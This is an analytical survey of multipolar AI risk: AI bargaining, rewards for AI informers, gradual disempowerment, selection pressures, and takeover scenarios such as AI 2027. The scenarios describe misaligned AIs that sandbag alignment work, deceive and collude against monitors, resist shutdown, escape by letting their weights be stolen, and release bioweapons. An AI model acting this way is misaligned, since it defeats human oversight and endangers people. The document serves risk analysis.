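Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests a way for two AIs to bargain when one has a secret weakness and can't safely reveal everything about itself. They could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them pass back only the facts that the bargain requires. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* develops a related idea, in which an AI discloses its secrets only to a counterpart that has committed to certain behaviour in return.

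| Obstacle | Between people and an AI | Between two AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength | Hard to measure on both sides | Copies might inspect each other |
| Shifting power | AIs improve much faster than people | Either AI may leap ahead |
| Promises nobody can enforce | People can change their laws, and an AI may outgrow them | A joint successor could carry out the deal |
| No natural limits to fighting | Few things in common | Both depend on computing power, which they could divide |

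AIs have the advantage in three of the four rows, but only once they can do these things. Clifton warns that early AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design successors or understand each other's inner workings. In that period, AIs may be little better than people at making peace. An AI that spends months making itself transparent may also fall behind one that doesn't.

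Even perfectly credible promises can lead to a fight. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs that lock in demands for 50% and 70% of the same resource. Each may have committed early to pressure the other, without knowing what the other would do. AIs could make their demands conditional, but a conditional program can still be greedy, for instance by demanding everything whenever it can prove the other side would give in.

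Rival AIs that disagree about how to divide the world might still defeat people first and settle the dispute later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union defeated Germany before they had settled the future of Europe. But an AI that expects its ally to turn on it afterwards has a reason to hold back some of its strength, and perhaps to leave people enough power to act as a counterweight.

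### Paying an AI to break ranks

The case for an AI alliance is weakest at the start, when people still own the data centres and power stations, write the laws, and decide which AIs can communicate and how much they learn about each other. Karnofsky accepts that if a plot became obvious, people could drastically reduce the number of AIs by shutting down the few places where most of the servers are. An AI that knows of a plot can therefore offer people valuable information in exchange for something it wants.

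Rewarding informers changes the conspirators' dilemma. If people add 1 to the payoff for every report, an AI that relies on its similarity to the other should keep quiet only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the other will choose as it does. If the reward is above 2, even exact copies do better when both report than when both keep quiet. People also need only one informer. If each of twenty conspirators has an independent 5% chance of reporting, the plot has a 36% chance of staying secret, compared with 95% if all twenty decide alike.

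People might be able to offer even an ambitious AI enough to expose a conspiracy it belongs to. If twenty AIs conspire as equals with a 50% chance of success, each can expect 2.5% of the future. People could promise 3% to the first one that comes forward and still keep 97% for everyone else. An AI with modest wishes would accept much less. People could also give at least part of the reward immediately, while the conspirators would get their shares only if they won.

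The informer would have to believe the offer, though people would have less reason to honour it once the danger had passed. Goldstein proposes limiting improvements in AI capabilities, so that the balance of power does not keep shifting, and letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a state of their own. An AI with legal rights could take people to court. Reputation might also help, because people will want the next AI to come forward, and it is more likely to do so if it can see that they kept their promise to the last one.

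Rewards also encourage false reports, since an AI could accuse an innocent competitor to get rid of it. People would have to reward only evidence they could check, and checking it becomes harder as AIs become cleverer than the people who judge them. Rewards stop working once AIs run the power stations, factories and armies without human help, because people could no longer stop a plot that an informer revealed.

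## The view that competition between AIs is itself the danger

A conspiracy requires AIs to agree on something, and an informer can expose it, but on the last of the four positions people could lose control of the future without one. Having several AIs of similar strength may well make a coup impossible. But they would still compete, as would the companies and governments that use them, and people could lose everything as a side effect. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list two ways this could happen, a gradual handover of power to AI and a preventive war between countries, alongside the familiar takeover by a misaligned AI. They argue that these risks rest on such different assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

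### The production web

The best-known story of this kind comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It runs as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing software companies turn it into "management assistants", which study a business's cash flow and messages and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
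2. Companies that automate their management pull ahead, so the others have to automate too.
3. The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Together with robot factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.
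4. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose their paper trail.
5. The companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
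6. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations win the public over with free houses, and after little more than a year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories. They divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting each other, but this doesn't help people.

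Critch thinks the ending never changes because the process hardly depends on who carries out each step. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, if a government shut down one company in the production web, a competitor could take over its business. Critch concludes that making each AI safe would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

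It is still puzzling that companies owned by people would destroy the air their owners breathe. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", which training shaped to run a business productively. So these AIs are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Competition explains why boards give them so much freedom, but not why they have the wrong goals.

### A race between two firms

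Competition can also do damage when every AI obeys its owner. Two delivery firms each earn $50 million a year, and each can let AI make none, half or all of its decisions. Handing over the first half saves a firm $10 million. Handing over the second half costs it $10 million, because nobody is left to catch the AI's mistakes. But AI also decides faster than people, so each step wins $20 million of business from the other firm. The first firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

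| | Second firm hands over none | Second firm hands over half | Second firm hands over all |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm hands over none | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| First firm hands over half | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| First firm hands over all | 90 | 70 | 50 |

Each firm earns more by handing more decisions to AI, whatever the other does. Suppose two firms start without AI, each earning 50. One hands over half of its decisions, the other follows, and both earn 60. Then one hands over the rest to earn 70, the other follows to limit its losses, and both are back at 50 with nobody in charge of either firm. Both would have preferred to stop at half, but the first stage had benefited them, so they had no obvious reason to distrust the second.

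If the second half cost a firm more than the $20 million it could win from its rival, there would be no trap, and both firms would stop at half of their own accord. A fine of more than $10 million for going past half would also stop them. The firms have least reason to stop when the AI's mistakes hurt other people instead of the firm.

A similar payoff table could apply to countries racing to build advanced AI, or to developers cutting safety work to keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use one to describe how supporters of a national race see the situation. They reject that view because they think racing is so dangerous that even the likely winner would do better to cooperate.

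### An economy, a culture and a state that don't need people

Even a fully automated firm needs customers with money and a state that enforces its contracts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI replaced people throughout society. The paper argues that society serves people mainly because it can't run without them, and less because they deliberately steer it by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

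In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies supply coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers another reason to automate those jobs.

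Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas needed human followers to spread. An idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and this text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, imitates the character after a few lines of prompting.

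States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live off oil, whose governments rely less on taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. AI could likewise generate most of a state's revenue. AI police and soldiers would also give a government more power than oil does, because they could carry out orders that people would refuse and stop protests before they grew.

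The comparison with oil states is the paper's best historical evidence, but it is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that predate large, easy revenues can evidently survive them, though Norway still needs its people to work and to staff its army.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state tried to rescue the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend entirely on a state that would no longer need them.

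The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less say in decisions. The paper compares this to the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither requires an AI that seeks power or disobeys its instructions.

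### Christiano's two stories

Christiano, who expects AI progress to be continuous, had described a similar decline six years earlier. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) consists of two stories, and only the second depends on misaligned AIs that seek power.

In the first story, AI becomes very good at any goal that people can easily measure, and the goals they can't measure fall behind. The police reduce the number of reported crimes, partly by hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. Investors try to use their profits to improve the world, and end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have succeeded. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the whole system becomes too complicated for them to correct, though there may never be a day when everyone agrees it has failed. The AIs cause this harm by successfully pursuing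 the wrong measures, without plotting anything.

In the second story, developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well. An AI that wants influence will perform well too, because that is how it gets influence. It stays useful and harmless as long as misbehaviour would get it removed. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes many automated systems fail at once. If people can no longer recover from such a failure, the influence-seeking AIs gain more by securing a place in whatever comes afterwards than by continuing to cooperate.

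These AIs don't need to make a deal, because the same crisis changes all their incentives at once. Rewarding informers would achieve little, since there is no plot to report. Christiano writes that the danger is the same whether the influence-seekers run on one computer or across the economy, and that a messy, spread-out world gives them more openings.

### Whatever spreads fastest

Christiano leaves open how common influence-seeking AIs would be. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they would become common even if they started out rare. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It needs only three conditions:

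- **Variation.** The individuals differ. Companies and armies will want different AIs for different jobs.
- **Retention.** New versions resemble old ones. Developers modify existing models and reuse designs and data that worked.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more of some models, and competitors imitate them.

Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to spread fastest. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends this. For example, one company tells its AI not to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will usually make more money. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey that draws on the same argument, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well.

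Selection can work quickly. If one AI in a hundred cuts corners, and the corner-cutters spread 10% faster in each generation than honest AIs, they make up about half of the population after 48 generations and over 99% after 100. AI generations could be very short. But if inspectors find and withdraw a tenth of the corner-cutters in every generation, their share slowly shrinks, because their growth relative to honest AIs falls to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per generation.

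Much therefore depends on who does the selecting. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the tame ones, and today they also decide which AI models to copy. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI spread, but points out that seeming useful does too. Selection by customers protects people only as long as customers can tell useful AIs from those that only seem useful. Selection also works only weakly against AIs that give up little by being kind, like the aligned AIs in the earlier example, which kept nearly all of their share while using a hundredth of their gains to help people.

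Bostrom follows competition further into the future in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes, beginning with the example of horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more valuable, but cars and tractors replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s, then recovered to almost 10 million because people had become rich enough to ride for pleasure.

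Unlike horses, people own property. About 30% of the world's income has long gone to the owners of capital and the rest to workers. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners, and there would be vastly more of it. People who kept their property could become extremely rich without earning wages. Others would start with nothing, since even in Denmark and Sweden about 30% of people owed more than they owned. Bostrom also thinks machines would invest more skilfully than people, so the machines' share of the economy would approach 100% unless people could get AIs to manage human savings faithfully.

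Bostrom then asks what would happen to the machines themselves. If they have minds, employers would make the most copies of those that worked hardest for the least pay. A mind could hire specialist software to do its arithmetic, then its conversation and finally its decisions, and one that kept doing these things itself would fall behind. At the extreme, the economy could have astonishing technology but no conscious beings to enjoy it. Bostrom calls this possibility a "Disneyland without children", though he does not predict that it will happen.

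Bostrom argues that evolution may have produced minds that enjoy music and friendship by luck, so it may not go on doing so. Even if life almost always died out before it became intelligent, anyone able to wonder about this would live on one of the rare planets where it survived.

### War with people as bystanders

Competition can also end suddenly. In Critch's "flash war", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and reports an attack, and the war that follows kills everyone, although neither AI had war as a goal. In one version the system retaliates automatically, while in another it misleads the people whose job is to order the retaliation.

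History gives some reason to hope that a person in the chain would help. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. But he had several minutes to think, and a country that expects its enemy's AI to act within seconds may not allow its own officers that long.

AIs could also fight for their own reasons, and people would be much easier to kill by accident than AIs. A war over data centres and power stations could cut off food and water to whole cities, even if neither side was hostile to the people there. Bostrom adds that the threat of retaliation may not deter digital minds. A side that lost nine-tenths of its population in an attack could restore it from backups. It might also tolerate losing factories that it could rebuild, since it could expect to live almost for ever. An AI might therefore accept a war that no human government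 would risk, even though the people killed in it could not be restored.

This deterrence problem is less serious early on, when AIs depend on a few chip factories that they can't quickly replace. A long war could be fatal for people too. Critch imagines two sides that each reluctantly build deadlier robots to hunt the enemy's citizens, until nobody is left on either side. But a slow war at least gives people time to make peace.

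### Would people let it happen?

The most common reply to all the slow stories is that owners and voters would step in. Governments regulate companies for much smaller reasons than human survival, and most of the world's AI companies and chipmakers are in a few large countries, few enough to negotiate with each other. Help for the unemployed might also be cheap. Bostrom suggests that after explosive growth, a single country could pay everyone on Earth a generous living wage with the share of its income that many countries now spend on foreign aid.

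Critch and Kulveit and colleagues both answer that countries that hold back would lose ground to those that don't. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Voters may therefore have the least reason to act while wages are rising, which is also when they still have the most power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, similarly finds no single event to guard against on this route. Much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

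A slow decline, however, has to continue for years without anything stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash or a revolt over lost jobs could stop the decline, and could also give someone an opening for an old-fashioned coup.

Aligned AIs could also warn the people they work for. If a board doubted whether its company still served anyone, it could ask the AI that ran the company, and an honest AI that was good at forecasting would tell the board if the oxygen was going to run out. Governments would hear the same from their own advisers. In the production web, the boards remain confused to the end, so this is a serious objection to that scenario.

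Good advice is less effective against the race between the two delivery firms, because it helps only if it leads to a binding agreement. Both firms could know the whole table and still end up in the bottom right-hand corner. AIs might also help people reach such an agreement, and Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that negotiate on people's behalf. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects aligned superintelligence to solve some of the problems that rapid progress brings, but warns that other problems will arrive before it does.

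A third reply is that competition has served customers well for two centuries by pushing companies that wanted only profit to make better and cheaper goods. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those customers had wages. Bostrom suggests that income from property could replace wages, but it might not preserve people's influence. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost power to factory owners.

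Those aristocrats didn't starve, however, and people disagree about whether a loss like theirs would be a catastrophe. If the economy grew a thousandfold while humanity's share fell to 1%, people would be ten times as rich. Bostrom thinks growth on this scale might sound like "modestly good news". Kulveit and colleagues would still call it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose what to do with most of the world's resources. Someone who cares more about comfort than control could reasonably disagree.

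But people who live very well on a small share of a huge economy may not stay comfortable without control. Growth doesn't create more land, and people with 1% of the world's income who bid against everyone else for land could end up with about 1% of it. They would also keep their property only as long as the owners of the other 99% respected it, because their own share would be too small to defend it.

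### What a singleton would solve

All four dangers arise because no one can make the competitors stop. A singleton could stop the two firms from handing over the second half of their decisions, withdraw AIs that cheat, guarantee everyone an income and prevent wars. Hendrycks likewise notes that unprecedented worldwide coordination could stop natural selection from shaping AI.

Rivals could form a singleton by treaty, but Bostrom explains why the treaty would be hard to enforce. A government could develop forbidden weapons or AIs on ordinary computers, leaving few physical traces. Lie detectors might help, but a leader could order a violation and then have the memory erased before the test. The signatories might therefore set up an enforcement agency strong enough to defeat any of them, and design it together so that they could all trust it.

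This agency would be a singleton, so a mistake in its design could be as dangerous as a mistake in designing the lone AI of the classic stories. Bostrom thinks the designers would have a better chance of avoiding mistakes than people do today, because they might be superintelligent themselves. But that should not reassure people much if the designers are AIs that don't care about them.

Human rulers could misuse such power too. Bostrom quotes Shulman's observation that a state could copy one loyal digital mind billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. The state could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse, but the copies would never refuse.

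## Takeover scenarios with several developers, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, people who expect rapid AI progress have written takeover stories much longer than the classic ones, with dates, budgets and several competing developers. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an early influence. Aschenbrenner expected AI to automate AI research by about 2027 while the United States and China raced towards superintelligence, and he wanted the American lead to be long enough to use part of it for safety. His essay is mostly about what companies and governments would do, while in the stories that followed the AIs also take sides.

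### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best known of these stories. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo that September, reports that over a million people read it within a few weeks.

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the field, and its competitors start three to nine months behind. The Chinese government gathers the country's best researchers around one company, DeepCent. By August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, the other American companies have about 50% between them, and China has 10%. DeepCent is only two months behind, partly because Chinese spies stole the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February. But OpenBrain's AIs speed up its research on algorithms 25-fold, so two months correspond to about four years of ordinary work. DeepCent's AIs speed up its research only tenfold, so it is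 falling further behind.

The American competitors hardly affect the plot. In July they release models almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. They also lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports the company.

In September OpenBrain trains Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person. About 300,000 copies run at roughly 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned and intends to build a successor loyal to itself instead of the company. Its weaker predecessor, Agent-3, notices that Agent-4 does some alignment work better when random noise disturbs its thinking, which suggests it had been using some of that thinking to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect a suspicious number of thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, somebody leaks the team's memo to the press, and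 foreign leaders demand a pause. A committee of company managers and officials must decide what to do, knowing that DeepCent is close behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 at work with some extra training and monitoring. Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to look after Agent-4's interests. The company has older models monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can no longer follow what it does, and Agent-4 colludes with it. By December Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but it decides against one because people could still shut it down. Instead, it gives politicians excellent advice, trades favours and waits. The possibility of opposition makes Agent-5 more cautious but doesn't save anyone.

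Only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. It is misaligned too, with somewhat different goals. In 2028 the two agree to support each other against humanity. Each warns its own government about the other country's new weapons and so gains more control over its country's armed forces. In 2029, when both countries are full of drones and missiles, the AIs propose peace, with a joint successor called Consensus-1 to replace them both. People believe that it will want both countries to flourish. This is the kind of merger that Dai suggested in 2008, but the compromise is only between the two AIs' goals. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in mid-2030 it spreads a dozen biological weapons through the world's cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

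In the "slowdown" ending, the American government centralises the country's computing power and brings in outside researchers. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), a summary of the story, explains that OpenBrain then switches to designs that keep the AI's reasoning readable, so people can catch misalignment as it appears. The resulting superintelligence obeys a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials. China's AI is also superintelligent by then, but misaligned and weaker, so the Americans can get its cooperation in exchange for resources in deep space.

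Both endings therefore include a bargain with a misaligned Chinese AI. People survive only in the ending where the American AI is aligned with them. Another American company's AI doesn't protect anyone in either ending. The Chinese competitor is at first the committee's reason not to slow down, and later becomes Agent-5's partner.

### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, Vitalik Buterin criticized the last step of the scenario's race ending rather than its dates, the usual subject of dispute. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters, germ-killing lamps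 and sensors in people's buildings.

Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and a boosted immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop measles from spreading. Measles would still spread after a tenfold cut, the low end of his range, and an AI designing a weapon could aim for something more contagious than measles.

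He doesn't need a perfect defence, however. Consensus-1 already has a great deal to lose, so Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter it from attacking. His case depends on three conditions:

- Local authorities, and not puppets of Consensus-1, run physical security in at least some places.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone's defences at once.
- It does not control what people see and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

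He thinks the first could go either way. On the second, he expects software to favour defenders in the long run, because developers can use the best bug-finding AI before they release a program. He argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write code without fatal holes, superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. On the third, he wants everyone to have a personal AI, even a slightly less clever one, that checks what a persuasive superintelligence tells them.

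In comments on his repost, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that no such second AI would be on people's side. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies and their AIs absorb, partner with or squash their competitors. Nearly all powerful AI then belongs to one of two misaligned groups, which can exclude the rest of the world once they make a deal with each other.

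Kokotajlo admitted that the race ending covers little of this. Buterin had found a real gap, because American companies with about half of the world's AI computing power drop out of the story without explanation. Kokotajlo's answer fits the plot but adds a step to it.

A misaligned AI that does most of the world's research could also hold back the defences that would stop it. In the comments, AI researcher Tom Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and become suspicious if the AI had left out a great idea. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could already list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power. OpenAI has not adopted them, and people don't treat this as proof of bad intentions. That comparison works better for questions on which experts disagree than for lamps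 and filters, whose benefits anyone can measure.

They also disagreed about how close a friendly competitor must be. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, since the stronger one could think of a strategy the weaker one had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the intelligence explosion and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but he expected the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought six months might be fine, because an AI would need years to build the physical means for a takeover. He took Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project.

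A country that survived a first strike could still lose. Kokotajlo pointed out that France might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still face an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. He conceded that a messy war seemed more likely than the clean strike in his story. He also agreed with Buterin that people shouldn't assume the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned.

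Yudkowsky asked the optimists why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had built one to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged. One missing product doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that people can fail to build a possible defence in time.

Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version in about five pages, showing who builds the defences, where the story departs from the original, and how the two misaligned AIs fail despite having won their leaders' trust. He predicted trouble with the dates, because it might take until 2028 to build a trustworthy checker, and by then Agent-5 could already be sabotaging the attempt. A reader, shanzson, took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, an alternative that gives people more credit for coordinating and defending themselves.

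### Three American companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, later explored a world close to the one Kokotajlo had said would make him more hopeful. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind OpenBrain, while DeepCent starts more than six months behind. In this version, Agent-4 also resists being removed.

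Close competition makes all three American companies release powerful models early. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die of overdoses. The public is furious, Congress demands access to the models, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris borrows NeuroMorph's methods for reading an AI's internal activity and trains Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned.

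Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down. Because it handles much of the company's security, it can let the next Chinese attempt to steal it succeed. In China it meets Deep-1, a misaligned model that grew out of the stolen Agent-2. Neither trusts the other, so they mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's operations, so that either would harm itself by betraying the partnership.

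The American government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly reports that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 has already cleaned up its own records and points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human experts aren't sure which to believe. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, and later gives most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

By then Agent-4 has escaped through China to a few commercial computing centres. It publishes its own weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. In response, the United States imposes sanctions and offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, choose Agent-4. Some of them put it in charge of weapons, and it hacks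 the weapons of others.

Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, now called Deep-2, put their chance of taking over at 10%. They can't wait for better odds, because Elara-3 has far more computing power and will soon overtake them. After an Iranian attack on an Elaris data centre fails to start the world war they need, they offer Elara-3 a deal. Elara-3 may keep the Earth, but Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the United States and its allies get the remaining quarter. Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI, will enforce the terms. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months to prevent cheating while factories make new chips for Consensus-1.

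Two misaligned AIs with a 10% chance of defeating Elara-3 should settle for anything worth more than a tenth of the universe, yet they get three-quarters. Elara-3 agrees because it cares about the people a war would kill and prefers a smaller, certain share to risking everything. If it has the other 90% chance of winning and values space in proportion to its size, accepting a quarter makes sense only if war would destroy more than about 72% of what a peaceful victory is worth. This split is more plausible if a quarter of the universe is almost as good for humanity as all of it. Either way, the misaligned AIs gain from being willing to cause harm that Elara-3 wants to avoid.

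People do much better here than in the race ending, but competition between companies is not the only reason, because the scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government is more competent. Its lead writer says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. In his view, close competition puts pressure on safety budgets but also brings powerful AI into public view sooner, so that society takes notice. It also produces a wider variety of AIs, which makes it more likely both that at least one is aligned and that at least one is not.

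In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out.

### One AI in many countries

Agent-4 gains influence by getting rival governments to run copies of it. Copies play a similar role in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), published a year earlier by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. In that scenario, an AI called U3 secretly takes control of its developer's computers, sabotages the safety work and spreads to rival nations and independent networks. It then uses faked intelligence to start a conventional war between the major powers.

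While they fight, U3 releases fast-spreading pathogens. These include mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which natural immune systems might not recognise. Civilisation collapses. U3 has prepared hidden industrial bases and recruited human helpers, so it rebuilds faster than what is left of the governments. It eventually keeps the few survivors in enclosures.

Several great powers oppose each other in this story, which helps U3. U3 is present on more than one side, so it does not need to bargain with a foreign AI as Agent-5 does. However, its copies must keep the same goals wherever they run. A government that obtained a copy would probably try to retrain it, so the plot works only if the copies can resist or deceive their new owners. The AI Futures Project makes the same assumption about Agent-4, which has "perfected the art of goal guarding" by the time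 it gives its weights away.

### Two futures without a takeover

Some recent scenarios do not end with AIs in control. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sorts five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings.

In "Decentralised mayhem", one ending of the gradual scenario "Plateau", the company FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in mid-2027. Competitors hire away its researchers, and four months later a second company, OmniAI, releases an open-weight model that is about as good. OmniAI built in protections against harmful retraining, but a research group breaks them by December. Hackers use the altered model, which nobody can recall, for a wave of ransomware attacks on shops, transport companies and town governments.

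Defenders recover slowly. NATO runs a cyber defence centre around the clock, and the European Union sets up a cyber police force. The United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By mid-2028 companies with closed models are selling stronger defences, and a wary balance follows. Defenders can be half a year late and still recover because the attackers' AI may have only shallow ideas and does damage mainly through the number of its attacks.

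In one ending of another scenario, "Big AI", a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. This suggests that even with several developers, people can lose influence to other people without any AI rebelling.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, describes what the organisation would like to happen. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. All AI research becomes public, which allows dozens of companies worldwide to catch up with the leaders. Each country could destroy the other's computing centres if the other cheated. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, list three uses for the extra time: solving alignment,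 spreading the power of AI widely, and keeping the process reversible.

The plan removes the head start that is so important in the other stories. It doesn't expect the winner of an uncontrolled race to have much of a lead, but argues that even a small one could leave a tiny group in charge of the world's only superintelligences "for some months". If research were public, other companies and governments could see a breakthrough coming, and a misaligned AI in one company would face systems of similar strength elsewhere.

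Openness might also weaken that protection by making the AIs more alike. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, had doubted that even hundreds of leading companies would help if they all trained on similar data in similar ways.

### Where opposition fails

The scenarios compare as follows:

| Scenario | Developers and gap | Who opposes the AI, and with what | When opposition fails | Main assumption |
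|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | OpenBrain; American rivals 3–9 months behind, DeepCent 2–3 | Safety staff, with older AIs as monitors | Late 2027, when the committee keeps Agent-4 running | Leaders trust the AI, and its one serious rival is misaligned too |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same | One American project, with AI whose reasoning people can read | It holds; the weaker Chinese AI takes a deal | Agent-4 accepts its shutdown |
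| Clymer | One leader; rival nations end up with copies of its AI | Governments and their armies | When U3 secretly controls its developer's systems | All copies keep the same goals |
| *Superhuman AIs Compete* | Three American companies a month apart; DeepCent over 6 months behind | Aligned Elara-3, with the most computing power; inspections | Partly, in December 2027, when Elara-3 gives up three-quarters of space | The side that cares about people pays to avoid a war |
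| CFG, "Decentralised mayhem" | Several; an open-weight rival 4 months behind | Cyber police, new laws, defensive AI | It holds, after heavy damage | AI agents stay limited |
| *AI 2040* | Dozens, brought level on purpose | Public research, inspections, threats to computing centres | It holds | The two powers strike a deal they can verify, just in time |

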